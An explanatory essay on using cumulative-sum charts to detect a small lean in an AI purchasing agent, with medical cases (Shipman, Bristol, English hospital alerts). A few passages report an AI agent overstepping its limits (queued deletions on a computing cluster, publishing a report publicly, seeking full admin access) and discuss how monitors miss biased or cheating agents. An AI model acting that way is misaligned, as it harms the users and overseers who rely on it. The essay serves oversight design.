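A better-informed reviewer can see the lean more easily, because some of the noise in the purchasing agent's scores comes from the reviewer's own uncertainty about prices, quality and delivery times. If better information halved σ, the lean would be 0.2 of the new standard deviation, and averaging would need about 270 orders to detect it instead of 1,100. The three-sigma rule would still flag only 2.6 orders per thousand. For the reviewer to flag half of the leaning agent's orders, σ would have to fall to a thirtieth of its original size.

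Better information can't reduce the noise that far if much of it comes from the agent. A language model that gives different answers to the same request actually places some orders too favourable to the supplier and some too unfavourable. If this variation accounts for half the variance, even a perfect reviewer can cut σ by only 29%, which raises the flag rate to about 2.1 per thousand.

Reading an agent's reasoning can help a reviewer more than scoring its actions more precisely. The reasoning might include a sentence about preferring the supplier because of an old note, which would be better evidence than thousands of scores and would also point to the cause. This is a strong argument for monitoring reasoning as well as actions, as OpenAI does, but this monitoring works only if the reasoning mentions the preference. OpenAI similarly says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat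 is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. An agent that picks products partly because of their position on the page may have no explicit preference to write down.

Anthropic made the opposite choice. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. The engineers wanted to stop the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and they found that the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results. They see this kind of check as complementary to monitoring the agent's reasoning. When the bias is small, hiding the explanations removes some persuasive excuses, but it also removes the text most likely to reveal a motive.

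People also seem to review more actively when they judge something larger. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake by the agent, so the figure doesn't measure how well people catch errors. Still, a plan can bring many small choices together. A manager who would approve each of 500 stationery orders might object to a quarterly plan that gives one supplier 60% of them.

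The most important advantage of per-action review is that it can stop an action before it takes effect, as the classifier did with the deletions that Claude queued on Anthropic's computing cluster. In another case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked Claude from publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In a third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked Claude from getting a role with full administrative control. A wrongful block usually does little harm by comparison, because the agent gets a message explaining the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

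There is some evidence that this prevents harm in ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier reviewed actions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap. Both groups had some form of per-action review, and the comparison suggests that the quality of that review matters a great deal for large errors.

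### When more reviewing adds nothing

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't fully share the agent's lean. Suppose the reviewer also leans towards the supplier, by an amount b. An order that is too favourable by δ will look too favourable by only δ − b. If the two leans are equal, the average score is zero however many orders the reviewer examines. If the reviewer shares 80% of the agent's lean, the remaining lean is 0.02σ, and detecting it takes about 27,000 orders instead of 1,100. The buyer would also underestimate the agent's lean by a factor of five.

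A reviewer may share the agent's bias because it is a model with similar training, or a person who reads the same flattering product description that swayed the agent. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and liked it were reviewers who shared the model's bias. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn of a related problem during development, where the step-by-step signals used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that learned a mistaken assumption in training would then pass an evaluation based on the same assumption.

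If three reviewers share the same bias, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and their agreement may even make the buyer more confident. This is why the errors of model reviewers need to be measured before anyone relies on their scores.

More reviewing can also fail to catch an agent's bias when the reviewers are unbiased. When two suppliers are nearly tied on price, quality and delivery, either choice is defensible, so a reviewer judging whether an order is acceptable should approve it, and so should a second reviewer. If the agent chooses the same supplier in nearly all of these close calls, it is biased even though every approval was correct.

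A reviewer who rejects only "clearly unacceptable" orders is using a very high threshold c. At 5σ, the unbiased agent triggers one flag in about 3.5 million orders and the leaning agent one in about 2.1 million, so no realistic number of approvals and rejections will reveal a difference between them. To find it, a reviewer has to record how far each order leans, including the orders that deserve approval, and keep a running total, as a cumulative-sum chart does.

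## How does a cumulative-sum chart find a small shift?

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up how far each score lies above normal and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The rule for adding scores must keep the total low for months when nothing is wrong and let it climb soon after something goes wrong. The usual method grew out of Walter Shewhart's control chart and Abraham Wald's sequential test.

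### From Shewhart to Wald to Page

*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a review of sequential statistics, traces the field of change detection to Shewhart's charts in 1931. A Shewhart chart ignores past observations, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as "information loss".

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from 1945, uses every observation so far. It compares two hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The tester updates the ratio after each observation and stops once the ratio is high or low enough to choose one hypothesis.

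For the purchasing agent, the two hypotheses are that its scores average 0 and that they average δ = 0.1. (All scores from here on are in units of σ.) If the scores follow a bell curve, an order with score x contributes this much to the logarithm of the ratio:

δ(x − δ/2) = 0.1(x − 0.05).

An order with a score of +0.8 contributes 0.075, meaning the leaning agent is about 8% more likely than the unbiased one to produce that score. The tester adds up these contributions and stops when the total reaches +2.94 or −2.94, which gives a 5% chance of error in either direction. These limits correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 to 1 for and against a lean. The test takes about 530 orders on average, while a fixed-size test needs 1,100. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, if the observations are independent and all come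 from the same distribution.

Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision. It also assumes that the agent has been biased either since its first order or not at all, but an agent might become biased at its 8,000th order, so a buyer has to keep watching. E. S. Page's CUSUM chart, published in 1954, uses the same kind of evidence and can run indefinitely.

### How the sum works

ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for the method, points out that golfers already keep a cumulative sum. They subtract par from their score on each hole and add up the differences, so a total of four means four over par. The total still works when par varies from hole to hole, and a cumulative-sum chart likewise works when the expected score varies from order to order.

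The standard's worked example lists the voltages of 40 small motors in production order, with a target of 10 volts. The readings jump around between 2 and 16, and a plot of them shows little. But the running total of their deviations from 10 climbs to +23 by the 15th motor, falls to −11 by the 32nd and rises to +11 by the 40th. The slope of the total over each stretch shows how far the average for that stretch is from the target. The motors averaged about 11.5 volts over the first stretch, 8 over the second and 12.8 over the third.

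A plain total has no natural alarm limit, though, because noise makes it wander further from zero as time goes on. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, explains the two changes that solve this. The chart subtracts a small *allowance*, k, from every score, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k), with an alarm when S > h.

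The *decision limit*, h, sets how much evidence is enough for an alarm.

Suppose k is 0.05. An unbiased agent's scores average zero, so its total loses 0.05 per order on average and stays near zero most of the time. The leaning agent's scores average 0.1, so its total gains 0.05 per order on average. Chance can still push an unbiased agent's total up for a while, but to reach the limit it has to overcome the average loss of 0.05 per order.

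Without the reset, the total would keep falling while the agent was unbiased, so a later bias would take longer to detect. After 10,000 unbiased orders, the total would be near −500. If the agent then became biased, the total would take about another 10,000 orders to return to zero.

The allowance is half the shift that the chart is meant to find, because the log-likelihood ratio for one order is δ(x − δ/2). Adding up x − δ/2 therefore adds up the evidence for a lean of δ, apart from a constant factor. The two bell curves also cross at δ/2, so a score is more probable from the leaning agent than from the unbiased one when it is above δ/2, and less probable when it is below.

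Xie and colleagues show that, because of the reset, the CUSUM equals the running log ratio minus its lowest value so far. This is the same as trying every possible starting date for the lean and keeping the one with the most evidence. The buyer therefore doesn't need to know when the lean began, and only has to store one number between orders.

### Fifteen measurements

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* demonstrates the method on 15 simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 5. The process mean is 50 for the first seven measurements, then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations, to roughly 56.5, for the last eight.

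A Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits would raise an alarm below 35 or above 65, and all the measurements fall within those limits. The largest, 60.7, is the fourth, taken before the shift. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Observation | Measurement | Standard deviations from 50 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
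| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The high fourth measurement raises the sum to 2.13, but the next three are ordinary and the sum falls back almost to zero. From the eighth on, every measurement is more than half a standard deviation above 50, so each one adds to the sum. The sum is just below the limit at the eleventh observation and crosses it at the twelfth, the fifth after the shift.

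The alarm is less good at showing when the shift began. A common rule, which Bourazas gives, dates the change to the observation after the sum was last at zero. In this example, that is the second observation, which is six observations too early because the sum happened not to return to zero before the real shift. The textbook's estimate of the new mean uses the same stretch of data and is a little low, at 55.2. For a buyer who gets an alarm about a purchasing agent, the apparent starting date is therefore a rough guide to which orders and software changes to check first.

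### How long until an alarm

One example could be luck, so engineers compare charts by their *average run length*, the mean number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. The textbook calculates it for charts that watch for shifts in both directions:

| Shift | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Same CUSUM with head start | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
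|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 28.7 | 40.4 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.35 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.30 | 4.01 | 2.36 | 3.71 |
| 3σ | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 2.36 |
| 5σ | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.02 | 1.46 |

The CUSUM detects shifts of 0.5σ and 1σ about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though it gives fewer false alarms. By 3σ, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts*, from the manual for the SAS statistics program, also cites a factor of about four at 1σ, while ISO's standard gives the figure as "up to three times faster". The factor varies with the size of the shift and the two charts' false-alarm rates.

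Engineers often add pattern rules to a Shewhart chart, such as an alarm after a long run of points on the same side of the centre line. SAS notes that these rules reduce the CUSUM's advantage. They are a crude way of using past observations, and the textbook warns that they make false alarms much more common.

In 1982, Lucas and Crosier suggested the *head start* shown in the table for processes that have just restarted after a repair. If the repair failed, the shift is there from the first observation, so they start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. With a shift of 1σ, the alarm then comes after 6.35 observations on average instead of 10.4. If the repair worked, the sum usually drifts down to zero and the head start makes no further difference. A head start would also suit an agent that has just received a new model or new instructions.

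An *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, chart replaces the sum with an average that gradually forgets. Each new value is

z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z,

so with λ = 0.2 the latest observation has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. A small λ gives the chart a long memory, and λ = 1 turns it into a Shewhart chart. In the 15-measurement example, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 raises an alarm at the tenth observation, two before the CUSUM. The table shows that this was mostly chance, since the two charts have almost the same average run lengths. With λ = 0.4 the EWMA gets faster at 3σ (1.95 observations) but slower at 0.5σ (58). For a lean of constant size, there is little reason to prefer one method to the other, and the CUSUM's link to the likelihood ratio makes it easier to design.

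### A chart for the purchasing agent

The textbook's chart is tuned for a shift of 1σ, ten times the purchasing agent's lean. A chart for a lean of 0.1σ needs k = 0.05 and a much higher limit. To choose the limit, the buyer first decides how often to tolerate a false alarm. Suppose the buyer accepts one per 10,000 orders, or about one every ten weeks at 1,000 orders a week.

David Siegmund's approximation from 1985 connects that choice to h. For a chart that watches one direction, writing b for h + 1.166,

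average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²).

The 1.166 corrects for the sum moving in jumps and usually landing a little beyond the limit. With k = 0.05, the formula gives 10,000 when b is about 40.1, so h is about 38.9.

The same formula gives the detection delay. A lean of δ adds δ to every score, which is equivalent to reducing the allowance by δ, so k − δ replaces k and b stays the same. Here k − δ is −0.05, and the delay is about 605 orders. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked Siegmund's approximation against simulations. For k = 0.5 and a false alarm every 200 observations, the approximation gave delays of 21.7 observations for a shift of 0.5σ and 7.3 for a shift of 1σ, and the simulated averages were almost identical.

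A fair comparison is with a rule that checks each order alone and has the same false-alarm rate. That rule would flag any order above 3.72σ, which happens once in 10,000 orders with an unbiased agent and once in about 6,800 with the leaning agent. So the CUSUM detects the lean about eleven times as fast. If the lean costs $5 an order, as assumed earlier, the buyer loses about $3,000 before the CUSUM's alarm and $34,000 before the single-order rule's.

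These figures are averages. The CUSUM's delay has a standard deviation of roughly 370 orders, so an alarm after 300 or 1,000 orders would be unremarkable. False alarms come at nearly random times, with about a 10% chance of one in any given week. The average delay of 605 orders assumes that the sum is at zero when the lean starts, which *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes is the worst case for a CUSUM. If the chart has already been running for a while, the sum will usually be a little above zero, and the average delay is closer to 530 orders.

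A single run can be misleading about how quickly a CUSUM finds a shift. In a published simulation, Xie and colleagues generated 500 observations with no shift, then more with a shift of exactly 0.1σ. No one could have spotted the change by looking at the data, but a CUSUM raised an alarm after only 60 shifted observations. That was lucky. Their limit is equivalent to h = 20 on the purchasing agent's chart, and by Siegmund's formula, such a chart takes about 250 observations on average to find the shift and gives a false alarm about every 1,000 observations. They report that halving the limit would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

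Nobody knows the size of a lean in advance, so it matters how a chart performs when it is set up for the wrong size. The table gives the average number of orders a chart takes to detect a lean for several allowances, each with h set for one false alarm per 10,000 orders.

| Chart | h | Lean of 0.05σ | Lean of 0.1σ | Lean of 0.2σ | Lean of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0 | 98.8 | 1,800 | 950 | 490 | 100 |
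| CUSUM, k = 0.05 | 38.9 | 1,600 | 605 | 245 | 42 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.1 | 25.5 | 2,100 | 710 | 220 | 29 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 7.4 | 5,300 | 2,800 | 890 | 15 |
| Single-order rule | – | 8,200 | 6,800 | 4,600 | 305 |

Overestimating the lean by a factor of two delays detection only modestly. A chart with k = 0.1, tuned for a lean of 0.2σ, still finds a lean of 0.1σ in about 710 orders. The common default of k = 0.5 is tuned for a lean ten times too large and takes 2,800 orders, because the leaning agent's total still drifts down and only an unusual run of noise can trigger the alarm. A buyer who copies that default from a quality-control manual would therefore lose most of the chart's benefit.

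Adding up the scores in batches and checking each total works nearly as well as the CUSUM for a lean of exactly the expected size. A buyer could total every 400 orders and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 35, which also gives one false alarm per 10,000 orders. Each batch has a 60% chance of revealing the lean, and detection takes about 670 orders if the lean begins at the start of a batch. The CUSUM's remaining advantage is that it doesn't have to wait for a batch to end. If the lean were 1σ, the batch method would need up to 400 orders to detect it, and the CUSUM would need about 42.

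The chart described so far detects only a lean towards the supplier. If the agent leaned away, the sum would stay even closer to zero than usual. To cover both directions, the buyer runs a second chart on the negative of each score. The two charts' false-alarm rates add up, so to keep the overall rate at one per 10,000 orders, each chart can have only one per 20,000. That raises h to about 45 and the delay to about 730 orders.

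If the agent may have been biased since its first order, a head start helps here too. Starting the sum at half the limit reduces the detection delay from 605 orders to about 380, but it also gives an unbiased agent roughly a 12% chance of setting off a false alarm before the sum first returns to zero.

### Large errors and combined charts

A single 5σ error, which the three-sigma rule catches 98% of the time, would almost never set off this chart, because it adds only 4.95 to a sum that has to reach 38.9. If the agent is otherwise unbiased, the allowance removes that amount over the next hundred orders or so. A sum starting from zero would need about eight such errors in a row to set off an alarm.

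The opposite settings turn a CUSUM into a Shewhart chart. With h = 0, nothing carries over from earlier observations, and each observation triggers an alarm if it exceeds k. Bourazas points out that a three-sigma rule for one direction is therefore a CUSUM with k = 3. Since the best allowance is half the shift, this rule is ideal for a shift of 6σ. Per-action review and the CUSUM are in this sense the same method at two extreme settings, and no single setting is good at detecting both large and small shifts.

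Engineers therefore often run both charts on the same data, though this produces more false alarms because either chart can cause one. In a statistics thesis, *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, Abeygunawardana (2007) simulated a CUSUM that averaged one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Adding a Shewhart chart with the same rate cut the average time between false alarms to 510 observations. When Abeygunawardana held the overall rate fixed, the combination found large shifts faster than the CUSUM alone but small ones more slowly.

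For the purchasing agent, running both charts makes each one moderately less sensitive. If each chart gets half of the false-alarm budget, the single-order limit rises from 3.72σ to 3.89σ and still catches a 5σ error 87% of the time. The CUSUM's limit rises as well, so it takes a little over 700 orders to detect the 0.1σ bias instead of 605. The two charts also cover medium-sized shifts poorly, and Abeygunawardana found that adding CUSUMs tuned for other sizes of shift fixes this. Three to five charts, including the Shewhart chart, were enough to cover all shifts of 0.4σ or more.

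A CUSUM also responds when scores become noisier without any lean, for example because the agent starts buying a less familiar kind of product. Bourazas describes a CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 200 observations on average, or about every 15 if the standard deviation doubles. The textbook recommends a companion CUSUM that tracks the spread of the scores, so that an engineer can compare the two charts and work out whether the average or the spread has changed.

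Abeygunawardana repeats a warning from the quality-control literature against designing charts to detect very small shifts, such as 0.2σ or 0.3σ. Every process's average varies naturally, so a chart that is sensitive enough will keep raising alarms about changes that don't matter. A factory can usually tolerate a shift of 0.1σ if its parts still fit, but the cost of the purchasing agent's bias adds up. The warning still applies to the agent because a chart this sensitive will also react to a small mistake in the baseline or to errors that several orders share.

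### When no other rule does better

Page designed the CUSUM chart by intuition, and the proof that it was a good design came later. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that no rule has the shortest delay for every possible starting time of the change, so "best" has to be defined. Gary Lorden judged each rule by its worst case, which is its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible history. He compared only rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen number, γ. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that the CUSUM becomes as good as any rule by this standard as γ grows without limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly optimal for any γ.

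*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) states that the exact result holds only when the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are both known. For the purchasing agent, the buyer must know the spread of normal scores and the exact size of the lean, and the lean must arrive at full strength and stay there. A lean that grows evenly to 0.1σ over 10,000 orders breaks the last condition. On a chart with k = 0.05, the sum has no upward drift until the lean passes 0.05σ, which takes 5,000 orders.

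Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. If the size of the shift is unknown, a *generalised likelihood ratio* chart tests every possible size as well as every possible starting date. This takes more computation, and the chart is optimal only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that the CUSUM remains optimal in the same limit for many kinds of dependent data, as long as the likelihood ratio accounts for the dependence.

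Xie and colleagues also consider the worst-case standard pessimistic. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder standard that averages over the history before the change. Under that standard, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which is closely related to the CUSUM, comes within a constant of the best possible delay. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. Even the Shewhart chart is optimal if the aim is to maximise the chance of catching a change at the very first observation. That aim suits an action that could delete a company's data, but not a small bias whose harm builds up over months.

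The theory also provides a simple formula for the shortest possible delay:

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to errors in language models' text and explains the reasoning behind it. A detector that gives a false alarm only once per γ observations has to collect about ln γ of evidence before it stops. D is the average evidence per observation after the change, measured as a log likelihood ratio, so the minimum delay is about ln γ / D observations. In that study, each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, so the minimum delay is only a few tokens. For the purchasing agent, D is δ²/2, or 0.005 per order. With γ = 10,000, ln γ is 9.21, and the formula gives about 1,840 orders.

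That is three times the delay of 605 that Siegmund's approximation gives for an actual chart. The two don't contradict each other, because the simple formula is exact only in the limit as γ becomes infinite. When the exponential term in Siegmund's formula is large, the CUSUM's delay is roughly

(ln γ − ln(1/D) − 1) / D.

For a small lean, the extra terms are nearly as important as ln γ. Here they subtract 6.3 from 9.2, which leaves about 580 orders. A sum made of tiny steps takes a long time to move far, so it has few separate chances to cause a false alarm in 10,000 orders, and a lower limit is safe. The simple formula would come within 10% of the right answer only if the buyer demanded fewer than one false alarm in about 10³⁰ orders.

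Setting the limit from theory can make detection slower than necessary. The standard guarantee is that a limit of ln γ on the log-ratio scale keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ or more. For the purchasing agent, that corresponds to h = 92 instead of 38.9. False alarms would then average one per 2.2 million orders, far fewer than the guarantee allows, but the detection delay would rise to nearly 1,700 orders.

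### Yes-or-no outcomes

Some reviewers can't put a number on how far an order leans but can say whether it favours the supplier at all. The CUSUM works for this kind of record too, and ISO's standard covers both yes-or-no results and counts. Only the allowance changes. If the chance of a "yes" is p₀ normally and p₁ after the change, each "yes" counts as 1, each "no" counts as 0, and

k = ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))].

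The likelihood ratio also gives the value of k. An unbiased purchasing agent's orders fall on the supplier's side 50% of the time and the leaning agent's 54%, so k is 0.52. Each order on the supplier's side adds 0.48 to the sum, and every other order subtracts 0.52. To average one false alarm per 10,000 orders, the chart needs a limit of about 22, and it then detects the lean after about 820 orders on average.

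Replacing exact scores with yes-or-no answers makes the delay about a third longer, which may be worthwhile if the answers are much cheaper or more reliable. With yes-or-no answers, the sum can take only certain values, so the buyer may not be able to match a chosen false-alarm rate exactly. The choice of question matters much more, because asking only whether an order is unacceptable discards nearly all the evidence, just as counting flags does.

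## What happened when medicine used these charts?

A surgeon, like a purchasing agent, makes many decisions that look defensible one at a time. Patients who die after heart surgery were often very ill beforehand, so a single death is weak evidence about the surgeon. If the death rate among a surgeon's patients doubles from 5% to 10%, about half of the deaths would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. Researchers proposed CUSUM charts for surgery in 1992, and since 2007 a team at Imperial College London has run them on hospitals across England. The charts helped expose one of the country's worst hospital scandals, but they have also produced hundreds of alarms that were hard to interpret.

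### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A factory can compare every part with the same target, but a surgeon's patients differ in their risk of dying. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) adapted the CUSUM to account for these differences in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. Their data covered 6,994 heart operations at one UK centre between 1992 and 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. They used the first two years to estimate how the risk of death depends on the Parsonnet score, a standard rating based on age, kidney function and other facts known before surgery. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% for the lowest-risk patients to 86% for the highest-risk patient.

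Write p for a patient's predicted risk of death. The odds of death are p/(1 − p), and R is the factor by which those odds would rise if the surgery got worse. Each patient then adds this score to the running total:

- ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp) if the patient dies
- −ln(1 − p + Rp) if the patient survives

As in any CUSUM, the total can't fall below zero. The chart subtracts an allowance, ln(1 − p + Rp), from each patient's score whether or not the patient dies. The allowance is larger for patients who were more likely to die, so an expected death adds less to the total than a surprising one. This is the same allowance used for yes-or-no outcomes, except that it is calculated separately for each patient.

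Steiner and colleagues set R to 2, so that the chart looked for a doubling of the odds. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 0 and one with a score of 50, the scores are:

| | Low-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death | 2.5% | 54% |
| Risk if the odds double | 4.9% | 70% |
| Added to the total if the patient dies | +0.67 | +0.26 |
| Added to the total if the patient survives | −0.024 | −0.43 |

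If both patients die, the total rises by 0.93, mostly because of the low-risk patient. About 28 survivals among low-risk patients cancel one low-risk death, while a single high-risk survival more than cancels a high-risk death. With the alarm limit at 4.5, seven low-risk deaths in a row would trigger the alarm, compared with 18 high-risk deaths. If every patient were assigned the average risk of about 6.5%, either death would add 0.63.

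The adjustment changed the charts' results for real surgeons. Trainees at the centre had a death rate of only 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart designed to detect improvement signalled in about March 1995. That signal might have led other surgeons to copy the trainees' methods. The adjusted chart did not signal, because the trainees had been operating on lower-risk patients. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled excess deaths just before the end of 1994, but the adjusted chart did not.

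Risk scores can't correct for everything. When a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a consultant took over and the case counted as the consultant's, which made the trainee's record look better than it should have. An AI agent's record would be inflated in the same way if it passed its hardest orders to a human.

A simpler method adds up actual deaths minus expected deaths. It leaves out the extra allowance, like the purchasing agent's chart with k = 0, and it was slower here too. When both methods were set to average one false alarm per 9,600 patients, or roughly one every nine years at this centre, the likelihood-based scores took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while the simpler scores took 485.

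Surgeons often see this difference plotted without the reset at zero, so a later decline takes longer to show. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated six deaths in a row after 93 patients with ordinary results. By the 100th patient, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, while the plain plot was over its limit in only 32% of runs. They still suggest showing surgeons the plain plot because it is easy to read, with a CUSUM in the background to raise alarms.

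### Bristol and Shipman in hindsight

Two British scandals became test cases for these methods. At Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the old records. The test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. For a team of heart surgeons in London, the test found no significant departure from expected results.

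Twelve years is a large difference for the same method applied to the same man. Even detection in 1985 would have come too late for many of Shipman's patients. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe a woman he killed in January 1986 as the 65th of 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. They also point out that detection in 1985 was possible only in theory, because nobody had mortality figures for individual GPs. Ritchie, reviewing a later book by Spiegelhalter, reports the stronger claim that the model would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives.

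These analyses started with people already known to have done harm. For a monitoring system, it matters just as much how many innocent doctors would be flagged. The public inquiry into Shipman's crimes commissioned a study of this, which covered 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the researchers made an extra allowance for differences they couldn't measure. The system still flagged twelve GPs, including Shipman. The other 11 had a substantial proportion of deaths in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. If the same proportion of GPs had been flagged across England and Wales, the total would have been about 320 out of roughly 27,000.

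So the chart narrowed the search, and a check of the circumstances completed it. According to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into events on a hospital's neonatal unit, Shipman's signal would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The signal alone wouldn't have shown that he was a murderer.

A less sensitive chart might have been enough. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001) plotted yearly death rates among Shipman's female patients aged 65 and over on a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits. The rates were outside the limits in 1993 and in every year from 1995 to 1998. Bristol's rate was within the limits for 1984–87 and 1988–90 but above them for 1991–95. Each yearly total already combined a year of evidence, and Shipman's killings caused a very large shift compared with a 0.1σ lean.

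### A simulated murderer

In 2008, Scottish researchers tested how well charts would detect another such doctor. They simulated 75 practices of 5,400 patients each, with death rates that varied as much as real Scottish rates do after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. They then added five or ten murders a year to one practice for three years. Each range below gives the chance of detection, first for a practice with a fairly low underlying death rate (the lower quartile), then for one with a fairly high rate (the upper quartile). The last column gives the share of 998 real practices that the same chart flagged on deaths outside hospitals and other institutions.

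| Chart | 10 murders a year, deaths outside institutions | 5 a year, deaths outside institutions | 10 a year, all deaths | 5 a year, all deaths | Real practices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, most sensitive settings | 95–100% | 44–96% | 53–95% | 27–86% | 28% |
| CUSUM, strictest settings | 85–99% | 25–88% | 42–92% | 19–79% | 15% |
| Shewhart, 95% limits | 82–100% | 8–93% | 9–92% | 1–64% | 3% |
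| Shewhart, 99.9% limits | 23–98% | 0–55% | 0–50% | 0–17% | 0.2% |
| EWMA, most sensitive settings | 69–74% | 35–61% | 15–36% | 4–27% | 28% |

The CUSUMs were the most sensitive charts overall, but they also flagged many more real practices, nearly all of them presumably innocent. The looser Shewhart chart detected ten murders a year outside institutions about as well as the strictest CUSUM, and flagged only a fifth as many practices. This is consistent with the theory, because a CUSUM given one figure a year for three years has only three numbers to add up, too few for its advantage to show much.

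The choice of deaths to count mattered as much as the choice of chart. A practice of this size would typically have about 59 deaths a year, give or take nearly 8 by chance, so ten more are easy to overlook. Only about 16 of those deaths would occur outside institutions, give or take 4, so ten more would stand out. But counting only deaths outside institutions would miss a murderer who worked inside a care home.

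The wide ranges come from the comparison with a national average. In a practice with unusually healthy patients, several murders a year only raise the death rate to that average. Similarly, a purchasing agent that had been choosing the supplier slightly less often than average could begin to favour it and look unbiased.

The researchers stopped at three years because a murderer who knew about the monitoring could move to another practice. Of the Scottish practices open at the end of 2005, 96% had existed for three years, but only 40% had kept exactly the same GPs. AI agents have a similar problem when a company replaces the model every few months and starts a new record each time. But they generate data much faster: the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a week, each with its own score, while a practice records about one death a week.

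Even a successful detection could come after 30 murders, so the system would be a poor way to catch killers. It would be more useful for finding many kinds of problems, including bad data and poor care, but its value would then depend on what investigators find when they follow up an alarm.

### England's hospital alerts

The best evidence comes from the Imperial College system, which runs monthly risk-adjusted CUSUMs for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust in England. (A trust is an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals.) Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, credit the system with a critical role in detecting the problems at Mid Staffordshire, where severe failings in emergency care led to a public inquiry.

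The designers worried that frequent false alarms would destroy confidence in the system, so they set a high limit. If nothing is wrong, each chart has a 0.1% chance of an alarm in a year. The system still generated 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 to hospitals and withheld the rest, usually because they involved very few deaths or repeated a recent alert. A median of 15 weeks passed between a chart crossing its limit and the letter to the hospital.

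A delay like that removes most of the benefit of fast detection. The purchasing agent's chart raises its alarm after about $3,000 of losses, on average. If the buyer then took 15 weeks to act, the lean would cost another $75,000.

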